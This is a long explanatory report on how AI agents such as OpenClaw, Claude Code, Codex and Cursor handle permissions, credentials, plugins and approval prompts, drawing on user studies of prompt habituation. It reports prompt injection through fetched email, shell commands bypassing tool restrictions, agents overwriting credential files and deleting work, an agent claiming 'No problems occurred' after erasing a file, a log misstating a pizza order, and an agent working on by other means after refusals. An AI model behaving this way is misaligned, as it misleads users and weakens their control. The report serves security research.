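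The August release added a choice of four permission modes for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full access. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, existing sessions without a chosen mode keep their earlier setting. This avoids disrupting existing setups, but installing the update doesn't by itself make an old session safer.

### Who can reach the agent

The network defaults are much stricter. The gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and even those require a login. The set-up process creates the login token, so the user doesn't have to know that one is necessary. A stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores them until the owner approves the code.

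These defaults protect users until they set up remote access to the agent, which is natural to want when it works while they are out. They can do this by making the gateway accept connections from the wider network, or by using a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and forwards them to the gateway. If the proxy runs on the same computer as the gateway, the gateway may treat internet visitors as local users, who get a higher level of trust.

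OpenClaw now looks for the labels that a proxy adds to each connection. If it doesn't recognise the proxy, it treats the visitor as an outsider, and it rejects the connection if the owner has turned off logins. The user still has to configure the proxy correctly. OpenClaw gives a good and a bad version of the configuration line that records a visitor's address, and they differ by a single term. The good version replaces any address the visitor claims to have, while the bad one keeps the claimed address and adds to it.

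Running the whole gateway in Docker causes a similar problem. Docker sends the traffic through its own forwarding rules, so an ordinary firewall rule may not stop incoming connections. The guide supplies the extra rules and recommends scanning the computer from outside to check which connections are open. A professional might do this routinely, but a home user who has switched on the firewall may reasonably assume that it controls who can connect.

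Jamieson O'Reilly's discovery of hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the open internet fits this pattern. According to GitLab's collection of security advisories, the gateway was local-only by default in versions up to 2026.2.9. If that also held for the installations he found, their owners must have changed a setting or put something in front of the gateway that made it reachable. The count may overstate how many pages strangers could use, because a page can be reachable from the internet and still require a login.

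Closing the gateway completely doesn't prevent prompt injection. The journalist who attacked his own Raspberry Pi didn't need to connect to the gateway, because the agent fetched his email.

### Where OpenClaw keeps credentials

OpenClaw stores most of its credentials as files in a folder named .openclaw, inside the user's home folder. These credentials include WhatsApp logins, keys for model providers and tokens for other accounts. The folder also holds transcripts of past sessions, which may contain private messages, file contents and any passwords the user pasted into the chat.

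The guide recommends setting file permissions so that only the user's own account can open the folder, and encrypting the whole disk. The permissions protect against other people with accounts on the same computer, and the encryption protects against someone who steals it. Neither protects against programs the user is running, including an agent outside a sandbox. On the default settings, the agent can therefore print its own keys with one shell command without asking first. OpenClaw lists a request to paste the full contents of this folder among the warning signs of an attack.

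The agent's browser has a better default. It uses a separate profile, which keeps out the accounts the user is logged into in their everyday browser. If the user instead connects the agent to an existing Chrome session, the agent can act as the user in every account that session can reach. The guide advises against using an everyday profile and suggests turning off password managers in the agent's profile. A separate profile is less convenient, because the user has to log in again to each site the agent needs.

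According to OpenClaw, the August release can deliver protected credentials to some services without including them in the text given to the model. This should make it harder for a hostile email to get the model to reveal a password. But ClawBeat reports that the secret store on the user's disk is not encrypted, so a malicious program that can read the user's files could presumably still copy the secrets.

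### Skills and plugins

Besides skills, which O'Reilly used to demonstrate an attack, OpenClaw accepts plugins, which carry at least as much risk. Plugins extend the gateway and run inside it, and OpenClaw tells users to treat them as trusted code.

For a while, OpenClaw tried to catch dangerous add-ons automatically. At the end of March 2026, its scanner began blocking plugins in which it found critical problems, as well as some software that skills depend on. It also blocked installation if the scan itself failed. Users who wanted the add-on anyway had to override the block with an option whose name contained "dangerously".

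By July, according to OpenClaw, the program had no built-in check to block dangerous code when a user installed or updated a plugin, and the old override had no effect. The replacement is an install policy, which uses a program supplied by the user to decide whether to allow each skill or plugin. A company with a security department can write such a program, but a home user will almost certainly not have one, and so has less automatic protection than in April.

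The remaining advice is to install only from trusted sources, choose an exact version and inspect the code before enabling it. A person without a software background can't inspect the code, and a plugin's download count isn't a good substitute. Inspecting a skill once isn't enough either, because OpenClaw monitors the skill's instruction file and loads any changes at the agent's next turn. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore change what the agent does mid-session.

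### Disclosed vulnerabilities and updates

The settings described so far are risky even when OpenClaw works as designed. Researchers and the project have also disclosed many vulnerabilities in it (faults that let someone bypass a restriction). Three disclosures from 2026 give an idea of the range.

One of the advisories GitLab lists covers a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.9. The gateway used a name supplied by the caller to locate a session transcript, without checking the name. A caller could therefore supply a name that pointed to a file outside the transcripts folder, such as the system's list of user accounts. The attacker first needed the gateway's token or password, which made the flaw much less useful against a private installation.

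On 17 July, Spain's national cybersecurity institute published an entry on a more serious flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026), versions before 2026.6.5 let a caller with limited trust exceed their approved actions by exploiting differences between the gateway and a connected device. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 on the current scale and 8.8 on the older one. A company's administrator could compare the version number with the one in use, but the entry is so technical that a home user would have trouble recognising that it concerned them.

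Trail of Bits, a security company, did the broadest review as part of an OpenAI initiative called Patch the Planet. Its researchers used Codex to help search for flaws and then checked the results themselves. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, 2 of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. Permissions sometimes got lost as a request passed through several steps. In other cases the program checked one thing and then acted on another, or a long-running task kept access that the owner had withdrawn. The project fixed all the findings that required action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

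A fix only protects people who install it. In February, OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater for some installations but left it off by default. Caution about automatic updates is reasonable, since the Cline attack arrived through an update. But anyone who leaves the updater off has to find out about new versions and install them, which is easy to forget when everything seems to be working.

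The list of vulnerabilities can also overstate or understate the danger to an ordinary user. Some of the flaws matter mainly when several people with different rights share a gateway, and may pose little risk to one person on a private installation. OpenClaw normally closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox. If an agent already has permission to read files and send mail, an emailed request could make it send out the owner's bank statement without getting around any of these, so the attack would not appear on the list.

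### The defaults of six programming harnesses

OpenClaw is an extreme case, but the developers of its rivals also disagree about which defaults are safe. Zhong and colleagues compared six programming harnesses. In their comparison, "project" means the folder where the user starts the agent. The two file columns apply to the harness's built-in tools, and the next column gives the number of ready-made rules for judging shell commands.

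| Harness | Files inside the project | Files outside the project | Rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, denies writing | 120 | On, but can offer to run a command without it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Denies | 75 | Off unless the user turns it on |
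| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, but can offer to run a command without it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Denies | 122 | Off unless the user turns it on |

By default, Copilot does not access files outside the project, while Cursor's built-in tools can read and change them without asking. However, Cursor runs shell commands in a sandbox by default, and Copilot does not. It is hard to say which is safer overall, and a user who switches from Copilot to Cursor has no reason to expect these differences if they haven't compared the defaults.

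"Denies" is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't cover shell commands. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, and in 77 of them a shell command had bypassed a restriction on the built-in tools. Gemini CLI and Copilot start with the sandbox off, so only the rules about the wording of commands can block such a command. Codex has a similar gap. Its file-reading tool prompts the user before opening anything outside the project, but its sandbox lets commands read almost anywhere, as Wiesen noted.

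A setting that "allows" actions inside the project is riskier than it sounds, because a project contains more than the document or program the user has in mind. Zhong and colleagues link this permission to cases where agents overwrote credential files, changed an editor's security settings and discarded unsaved work. The project's boundary also depends on where the user starts the agent. If they start it in their home folder, the project in effect includes all their files.

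A sandbox that is on by default doesn't always stay on. If a command fails inside it, Codex or Cursor may offer to run the command again without the sandbox. The user then has to decide whether the sandbox blocked a legitimate action or an unsafe one, which is a decision it was supposed to spare untrained users.

The table's entry for Claude Code is out of date for many new sessions, which now start in auto mode. In this mode, a model makes most of the decisions that the table describes as "asks". According to Anthropic, the older behaviour is still available as Manual mode. Users who had saved a different starting mode generally keep it, and the first session to start in auto mode shows a notice.

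The names of settings can also mislead. Claude Code has a mode called "accept edits", which sounds as if it covers changes to the text of a file. According to Anthropic, it also lets the agent move and delete files in the working folder without asking. A user may be in this mode without having selected it, because a project can contain a settings file that sets the starting mode and overrides the user's personal setting. Anthropic prevents such a file from turning on auto mode or bypass mode, but the file can still turn on "accept edits". Someone who opens a stranger's project may therefore start with the stranger's choice of which actions need approval.

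### Agents at work

Products aimed at office workers tend to ask for access in terms people can understand. Choosing folders for Cowork, for example, requires no knowledge of shells or tokens. But folder limits didn't protect Davidov's photographs, and they don't restrict what the agent can do in an online account the user connects.

Employees can also install an agent at work without telling their employer. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, describes OpenClaw as having privileged access, which is the right to change a system or to reach most of what is on it. Companies normally watch this access closely and usually know which people have it, but they won't know that an agent installed this way has it too. As Jones and colleagues pointed out, other systems can't reliably distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, so the company's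 records will probably attribute them to the employee.

Under OpenClaw's guidelines, a shared company agent is acceptable if everyone who uses it belongs to the same trusted group and the agent does only company business. It should have its own machine or isolated environment, browser profile and accounts, and nobody should sign it into a personal Apple or Google account. If an employee instead installs OpenClaw on a work laptop and connects the accounts already open there, a successful attack could reach both the employee's private messages and the company's files.

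Once the agent is in a workplace chat such as Slack, anyone who can message it can make it use its tools, within the limits of its settings. A colleague with no access to a confidential folder could ask the agent to summarise it. The colleague might mean no harm, and the agent's owner may not have thought of the agent as a way into the folder.

OpenClaw is nevertheless becoming easier to share. ClawBeat reports that version 2.0 introduced cloud sessions in which several people work with one agent. The August release also added optional roles, but OpenClaw cautions that these organise people who already trust one another and do not isolate hostile users, so the product's security still depends on everyone who shares it being trustworthy.

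### The case for wide access

People still have good reasons to install agents. In TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics*, Huang tells an event in London that AI has "become useful" and gives examples that range from programming and marketing to laboratory work and drug discovery. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so he has an interest in their spread, but agents also appeal to people with smaller jobs to do. Yue had too much email, and Davidov wanted a desktop organised. People with no technical skills arguably gain the most, because they can't write a script to do such work themselves.

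Agents also need access to do their work. An agent can't clear a mailbox, for example, without being able to change it. In programming, the project folder seems a natural boundary, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents have legitimate reasons to leave it. Programs read settings from the user's home folder, installers write to shared locations, and people keep related work in several places. Sandboxes in the researchers' collection blocked people from testing and building their own software and using the computer's graphics processor.

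Huang recommends running an agent inside an isolated container with the minimum rights for each task, and Nvidia has built a system called OpenShell to do this. The approach works well when somebody knows beforehand what a task requires. But people give a personal assistant new kinds of tasks whenever they think of them, and they may not know which rights those tasks involve. Huang says the system would also report violations to a person who decides what to do. In a company that person could be a specialist, but at home it is the same user who couldn't set the limits.

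OpenClaw's hardened baseline shows how a strict default limits what an agent can do. It turns off the agent's tools for running commands and handling files, which leaves little more than an assistant that can exchange messages. A user who installed OpenClaw to tidy a downloads folder would have to turn those tools back on first. OpenClaw also describes asking a human before acting as "noisy for busy agents". It gives no figures for how many people would leave if the agent asked more often, so the size of that loss is a matter of judgement.

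Safeguards also vary greatly in how much effort they require. OpenClaw's login token takes none, because the set-up process creates it, and a pairing code takes one step for each new contact. Approving commands takes the user's attention every time. Inconvenience is therefore a much stronger argument against permission prompts than against closed networks or automatic tokens, and whether prompts are worth the interruption depends on how much a user can learn from them.

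## What a permission prompt shows and what the user would need to know

A permission prompt usually shows the command an agent wants to run, but the user has to decide whether to accept the command's effects. Those effects depend on things the command may not show, such as the contents of a script or what is already on the disk. Zhong and colleagues call this the information gap. The agent lacks this information too, so the user can't get it just by asking the agent. In one report the researchers collected, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after it erased a file.

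### What an informed approval requires

To allow an action for good reasons, a user needs to know roughly four things about it:

- What will change. This covers files, settings and online accounts, including anything altered by programs that the command starts.
- Whether the user asked for it. A change can be harmless and still have nothing to do with the task.
- Whether anyone can undo it. Deleting a file that also exists in a backup costs a few minutes, while deleting the only copy may cost years of work.
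- Where data will go. An action may leave every file intact and still send one of them to a stranger.

Programmers seem to consider much the same things when they can. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3 per cent said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 69.2 per cent said they were less likely to allow deletion. One interviewee relied on backups and git to recover from mistakes. Another considered where an agent would send the code and whether a company might train models on it.

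Users can learn little about most of these points from a command. They know what they asked for, but they can only compare it with the command if they know what the command does. An agent can also do more than the user asked while staying within its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action, and how. Irreversible actions could then carry a stronger warning or require a second confirmation. This looks like one of the easier improvements to make, although the harness would need information about the user's backups to judge reversibility correctly.

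People probably overlook where their data goes most often, because a request to read a file looks harmless. In the survey, 98.1 per cent of respondents were more comfortable with read-only permissions, while 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These preferences conflict whenever an agent asks to read a file whose name doesn't indicate that it contains a password. Reading the file changes nothing on the disk, but the user can't take back the text once the agent has sent it to the model.

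### A long command with a small effect

Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex. The user asks the agent to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo. Codex then asks for permission to run a script, written as one long line, that works as follows:

1. An opening setting, `set -e`, makes the script stop if one of its commands fails.
2. A test checks that the file exists. If it doesn't, the script prints an error message and stops.
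3. The command `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` makes the replacement.
4. A search lists the lines that contain either word, which lets the agent see whether the replacement worked.

The file has two lines, "hello" and "world", and the script changes the first to "replaced". Only the sed command changes anything, and the rest of the script guards against errors and reports back to the agent. The user's original request was much easier to read than the permission prompt for carrying it out.

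An office worker would have trouble finding the sed command, let alone judging it. A programmer can probably read the whole script in a minute but might still miss some of what it does. The two dots in "../foo" mean that the file is in the folder above the one where the agent is working. The command also replaces "hello" inside longer words, so "Othello" would become "Otreplaced". It keeps no copy of the old text, and changing "replaced" back to "hello" would also change any "replaced" that was there before. These details don't matter in a two-line file, but they would if the file were the manuscript of a novel.

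Most of the problem would be solved by a prompt in plain language, which could read, "Replace 'hello' with 'replaced' everywhere in foo, which is outside your project folder." Researchers have tried showing people descriptions of actions instead of code, for example in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

### A short command with an unknown effect

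The other example is the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs the Python program in the file setup.py. Programmers often give this name to a script that installs a package, so the prompt looks routine. But Zhong and colleagues point out that approving the command authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt would look the same whether the script copied a few files into place or sent the user's SSH key to a stranger.

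Rewording this prompt in plain language doesn't help much, because "run the setup script" describes the harmless script and the malicious one equally well. To learn more, the user would have to open setup.py, and then any other files it loads or programs it downloads. A programmer could do this, but is unlikely to bother for such an ordinary command. The agent could read the script and summarise it, but in the OS-Blind tests described earlier, both Claude models ran harmful project scripts without looking inside them.

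| What the user needs to know | The Codex script | `python3 setup.py` |
|---|---|---|
| What will change | Every "hello" in one file, if the user can read the sed command | Not shown |
| Whether the user asked for it | Yes, it matches the request | Unclear without reading the script |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Not shown, and the script keeps no copy of the old text | Not shown |
| Where data will go | The lines found by the search go back to the model | Not shown |

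Zhong and colleagues conclude from such prompts that users cannot make informed approvals. This slightly overstates the problem for the Codex script, since a programmer who takes the time can work out what it does. For setup.py, their conclusion seems right even for experts, unless they look at something outside the prompt. An attacker who has hijacked the agent may also influence what the prompt says.

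### What an answer covers

When the Codex prompt offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", the user has judged only one replacement in one file. According to Zhong and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, Codex matches a user's own rules against the beginning of a command, so this rule would also cover other commands that start with `sed -i`. Sed is a general tool for editing text, and the -i option makes it write the result back to the file. Another `sed -i` command could therefore delete every line of a document or add a line to the shell's start-up settings.

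In one of the 290 reports, attackers exploited commands that a harness allowed without asking the user. They added arguments (the words after a command's name that specify what it should do) that made the commands write files and run code of the attackers' choosing.

A narrower rule would be safer for sed but would not help with setup.py. Even if the rule permits only the exact command `python3 setup.py`, the file's contents can change after the user approves the command. The agent may edit the script, or an update may replace it. The rule will still match because the command stays the same.

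*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems and five commercial agents, reports that most of the commercial agents let users change permissions after granting them. But to withdraw a permission, a user has to remember granting it and realise that it covers more than they intended. People who can't read the command they approved are unlikely to realise this before something goes wrong.

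The effect of refusing a request can be just as unclear. A programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was using Codex to fix a fault, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the programmer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer felt that it had found a way around the refusals. The agent may not have broken any rule, since agents often try another method when a user denies the one they proposed. But the programmer couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limit that the refusals were meant to set.

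This happens because the user refuses a command but usually objects to an effect. Someone who denies a request to open a password file may mean "use some other file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues recommend that harnesses let users say which they mean. That would be useful, but the harness could enforce the broader refusal only if it could recognise every action that needs the password.

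### What people know about the agents they use

A user who can't learn much from the prompt might still decide sensibly if they understand in general what the agent can do. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, March 2026) found that many people lack that understanding. The study drew on interviews with 16 people aged 20 to 38, including non-technical users, technical users and experts who had set up agents themselves. Some had used OpenClaw or something similar, while others knew such agents only from tutorials, news or friends.

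Participants of all technical backgrounds could name security or privacy as a concern, but 12 of the 16 recognised that agents were risky without knowing concretely what a skill can do. Some thought of skills as reusable instructions, while others suspected that they ran code but couldn't say what kind. One participant didn't know whether to imagine an extension, a script or "just a smarter prompt", which would pose very different levels of danger. A user who doesn't know what a skill can do has little basis for answering a prompt that asks whether to install one.

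They also knew only some of what an agent could reach. People thought of documents and API keys, which programs use to access online services, but tended to forget browser data, shell settings and programs left running in the background. Some had assumed that the agent would ask before each meaningful step, but revised this during the interview when Peng and Li described an agent that took several steps by itself. Others knew that people recommend Docker or a sandbox but couldn't explain what these would protect.

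Participants also doubted that they could completely remove an agent. They could imagine deleting the application, but didn't know how to check whether it had left behind credentials, packages, changed settings or scheduled tasks. Technical users shared this worry because they knew how many parts of a computer an agent can change. A permission prompt would not have helped them much, since it covers a single action and they wanted to know what remained after hundreds of them.

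Several non-technical participants said they would ask a knowledgeable friend to install the agent, or pay somebody to do it, and would then trust that person's judgement about security. This is sensible for the installation, but that person is usually not there when the first permission prompt appears.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these gaps in knowledge are among users, and people who had never used an agent would be expected to know less about one. But the experts were also uncertain, which suggests that technical experience alone does not give users this knowledge.

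The programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were much more confident. Of the programmers, 73.0 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, and 70.1 per cent of those asked about permissions said they paid close attention to them. But only 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. Of the 107 people who answered, at least 24 said they paid close attention to permissions but did not say they read the requests carefully.

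These answers can be consistent, because a person can skim a request while looking for a particular danger. Of the respondents, 31.8 per cent said they checked which file a request named, and three-quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it works badly for a request involving setup.py, which names an ordinary file and contains no word like "delete".

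Users can also pay attention to a prompt without understanding it. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents only partly or not at all, and 62.6 per cent of the survey's respondents doubted whether agents did what they claimed. However, one interviewee found individual permission messages easy to understand.

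All of these figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone answer a prompt. People tend to overrate their own understanding and care, so the true figures for both are probably lower. The researchers also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online groups, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

### Whether showing more helps

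One remedy is to give users more information. After an agent finishes, Peng and Li's prototype, AgentTrace, shows the order of the agent's actions, the files and services it touched, the permissions it used, the reason for each step and the changes that remain.

Twelve people who had not taken part in the interviews tested AgentTrace. They examined three scenarios, such as an agent that completed a job but left a background process running, both in AgentTrace and as an ordinary chat summary with a simple log. With AgentTrace, they answered 84.7 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 61.3 per cent with the summary and log. They also spotted 3.8 out of 5 risky actions, compared with 2.1. With the ordinary summary, people often understood that the task had succeeded but missed changes to shell settings or an opened network connection.

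Peng and Li wrote the test scenarios themselves and designed AgentTrace to display the kinds of facts they asked about. The prototype was a mock-up, so it did not have to detect changes on a real computer. The test does show that people can use such information when someone has collected it correctly.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had less success in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and produces a running account of its steps, called a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents.

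In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and could watch, correct or take over its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. The information was available to them, but it came with a lot of repetitive text and many screenshots.

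The log could also be wrong. One participant ordered pizza with side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items, and believed it, but the basket contained only two. A longer log would not have corrected this, because the log was the agent's own account of its actions.

The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. The comparison is only rough because each design was tested with different tasks.

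Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The process frequently was reasonable, but the agent had made a mistake in one of the steps. A user who reads a sensible plan before approving a command could be misled in the same way. For example, "Find duplicate photographs, then remove them" is a good plan, but the user can still lose photographs if the agent misidentifies the duplicates.

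For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks with either this interface or the original one. They were slightly faster with the new design, particularly when they correctly found an error, which took about 230 seconds instead of 271. Accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new design and 72.9 per cent with the original, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. The sample was too small to rule out a real gain or a small loss.

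Confidence rose most among participants who accepted an incorrect answer, from 3.64 out of 7 with the old interface to 4.82 with the new one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks in the checklist of requirements contributed to this. They had designed the checklist to follow the agent's own account, so it also ticked requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met.

The two prototypes' results may differ partly because their information came from different sources. The changes to the computer that AgentTrace showed were accurate because Peng and Li had written them into the scenario. The Magentic-UI checklist set out the agent's own claims more neatly. The tasks also differed, since recalling whether an agent edited a settings file is easier than judging whether it chose the right ticket price. Still, a permission prompt that listed the affected files would help a user more if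 the harness or operating system produced the list than if the model predicted it.

None of these tests measured how well people answer permission prompts. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent asked for approval before irreversible actions, but the researchers scored whether the task came out right. In the other tests, people examined finished work and had several minutes for each task. Someone answering a prompt has less to read, but has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet and usually wants to continue with the task.

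### Active checking that misses the fault

More information also can't help much if people don't know which check would reveal a problem. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some described long exchanges in which they answered an agent with little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix something, and checked only whether the final result worked. Several realised they hadn't been checking properly only when they noticed an obvious mistake, such as a reference to an article that didn't exist.

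The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, which was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee a correct solution.

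Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results and missed the other 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so their confidence was not a useful sign of whether they had missed something.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests before accepting the code. But in 23 cases these checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

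In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant who ran an example without a refund would see the right total every time. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero, but participants first had to think of testing a refund.

A permission prompt that shows the command `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does. To find out, the user would need to open the script and read it. A person who doesn't know this may read every prompt carefully and still not know whether the command is dangerous. The user could ask the agent whether the command is safe, but the answer comes from the same model that proposed it and may rest on the same mistake.

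People can learn to check better. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. They aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence stayed about as high as before. A person who approves commands at home also rarely gets feedback this quickly, since a stolen password may cause no visible trouble for months.

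A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

The results also varied with the defect, from 8 per cent fixed in one task to 75 per cent in another, so a different set of tasks would change the overall rate. The researchers planted the defects themselves, and a current agent working on a real project might make fewer or different mistakes.

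Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and the seven advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference. The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident. Everyone in the study had some programming knowledge, but people who can't read code are unlikely to be better than the beginners at noticing what a command leaves out.

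## How repeated prompts turn approval into a habit

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps returning without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who has approved forty harmless commands in an afternoon has learned to treat a permission prompt as a step to click through, and may approve the forty-first without reading it. Habituation also affects users who could judge the command if they stopped to read it, so it is a separate problem from not understanding the prompt.

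Users can easily get into the habit of approving an agent's commands. The agent waits for an answer, so approving a command lets it resume work immediately, while reading the command carefully brings no immediate benefit as long as the commands are harmless. A user who approves something harmful may find out much later or never, and so learns little from the mistake. Some programmers told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust.

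### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Habitual approval was a problem for software makers long before AI agents. On early Android phones, anyone installing an app saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading text messages or using the internet. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Google did not review the apps at the time, so security depended heavily on whether people read the list.

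In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a coffee shop. The 25 had to find and install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. After a participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

Of the 24 participants with usable results, 4 (17 per cent) had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked but knew the page listed them, and the other ten didn't know the list existed. In the online survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

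Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list said they had stopped reading it. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location, because so many did. Felt and colleagues suggest that warning fatigue may be the reason, since about 90 per cent of apps triggered a warning. This is thin evidence for habituation, because it rests on a few people's memories and the researchers observed each person only once. Many participants had never noticed the list, and reading it would not have helped everyone, since only 8 of the 302 people who took a three-question quiz about permissions got every answer right.

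A year later, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported more encouraging results for web browsers. The study covered 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it with the makers of Chrome and Firefox. When a browser warned that a site might spread malicious software or steal passwords, users continued to the site in only 9 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the browser and the type of warning.

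Users were much more willing to ignore certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity. They continued past 33.0 per cent of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome. Nearly all the warnings about malicious sites were correct, but many certificate warnings appeared only because a site's owner had set it up badly. Someone who has ignored ten such warnings without harm has some reason to ignore the eleventh. They may also decide quickly. Of the users who continued past Chrome's certificate warning, 47 per cent decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47 per cent of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds.

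The two browsers differ partly because Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit, so each visit was counted again. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who sees warnings on two sites, leaves one and visits the other nine times. That user would have continued past half of the warnings in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome, despite behaving the same way in both. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have made users pay less attention, but Akhawe and Felt could not confirm this because they did not measure how often users returned to the same site.

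Technical skill doesn't seem to prevent the habit. In several of Akhawe and Felt's comparisons, people who used Linux or early test versions of a browser ignored warnings more often than ordinary users did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use agents, similarly found that those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after adjusting for how much they used agents.

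### How far the comparison with agents holds

An agent's permission prompt is more like a browser's certificate warning than its warning about a malicious site. A browser shows a malicious-site warning, with advice to leave, when the site is on a list of suspected sites. An agent's harness usually shows a prompt because the command belongs to a broad class that needs approval, so the user learns almost nothing from the prompt about whether this command is dangerous. Users therefore see many prompts for harmless commands and learn to ignore them.

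Agents also ask for permission far more often than Android apps did. An Android user saw one list of permissions for each app, while a Claude Code user can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. The prompts look alike, but the commands in them keep changing. A user who learned what "full Internet access" meant on Android could apply that knowledge to the next app, whereas an agent may write a command that nobody has seen.

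Android users could also rely on other people. In the coffee shop, 22 of the 25 participants read reviews before choosing an app, and Felt and colleagues hoped that the minority who understood permissions could use reviews to warn everyone else. People approving an agent's command have no reviews to read, because the agent has only just written it.

Users can refuse an agent's command more easily than they could refuse an Android app's permissions, which should make agents safer. Refusing the permissions meant doing without the app, but an agent will usually try another way if the user refuses one command. If users still approve nearly everything, the inconvenience of refusing is probably not the main reason.

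### Approvals, allow rules and bypass mode in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure had risen to 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Growing habituation could explain the fall, but so could better models that propose fewer bad commands. Users may also have changed their settings so that different commands triggered prompts. Anthropic does not follow the same group of users from March to August, so the two figures can't separate these explanations.

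Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so reluctance to contradict the agent is unlikely to explain why they approve its commands. A plan usually describes the work in ordinary language, and it concerns something users know well, which is what they want done. People also reject plans to improve them, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

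Some products ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) names the programming agent Devin as an example. Approving a plan greatly reduces the number of prompts, but the user doesn't see the commands that will carry it out. The same paper points out that plans and previews of file changes give users more information than a bare command.

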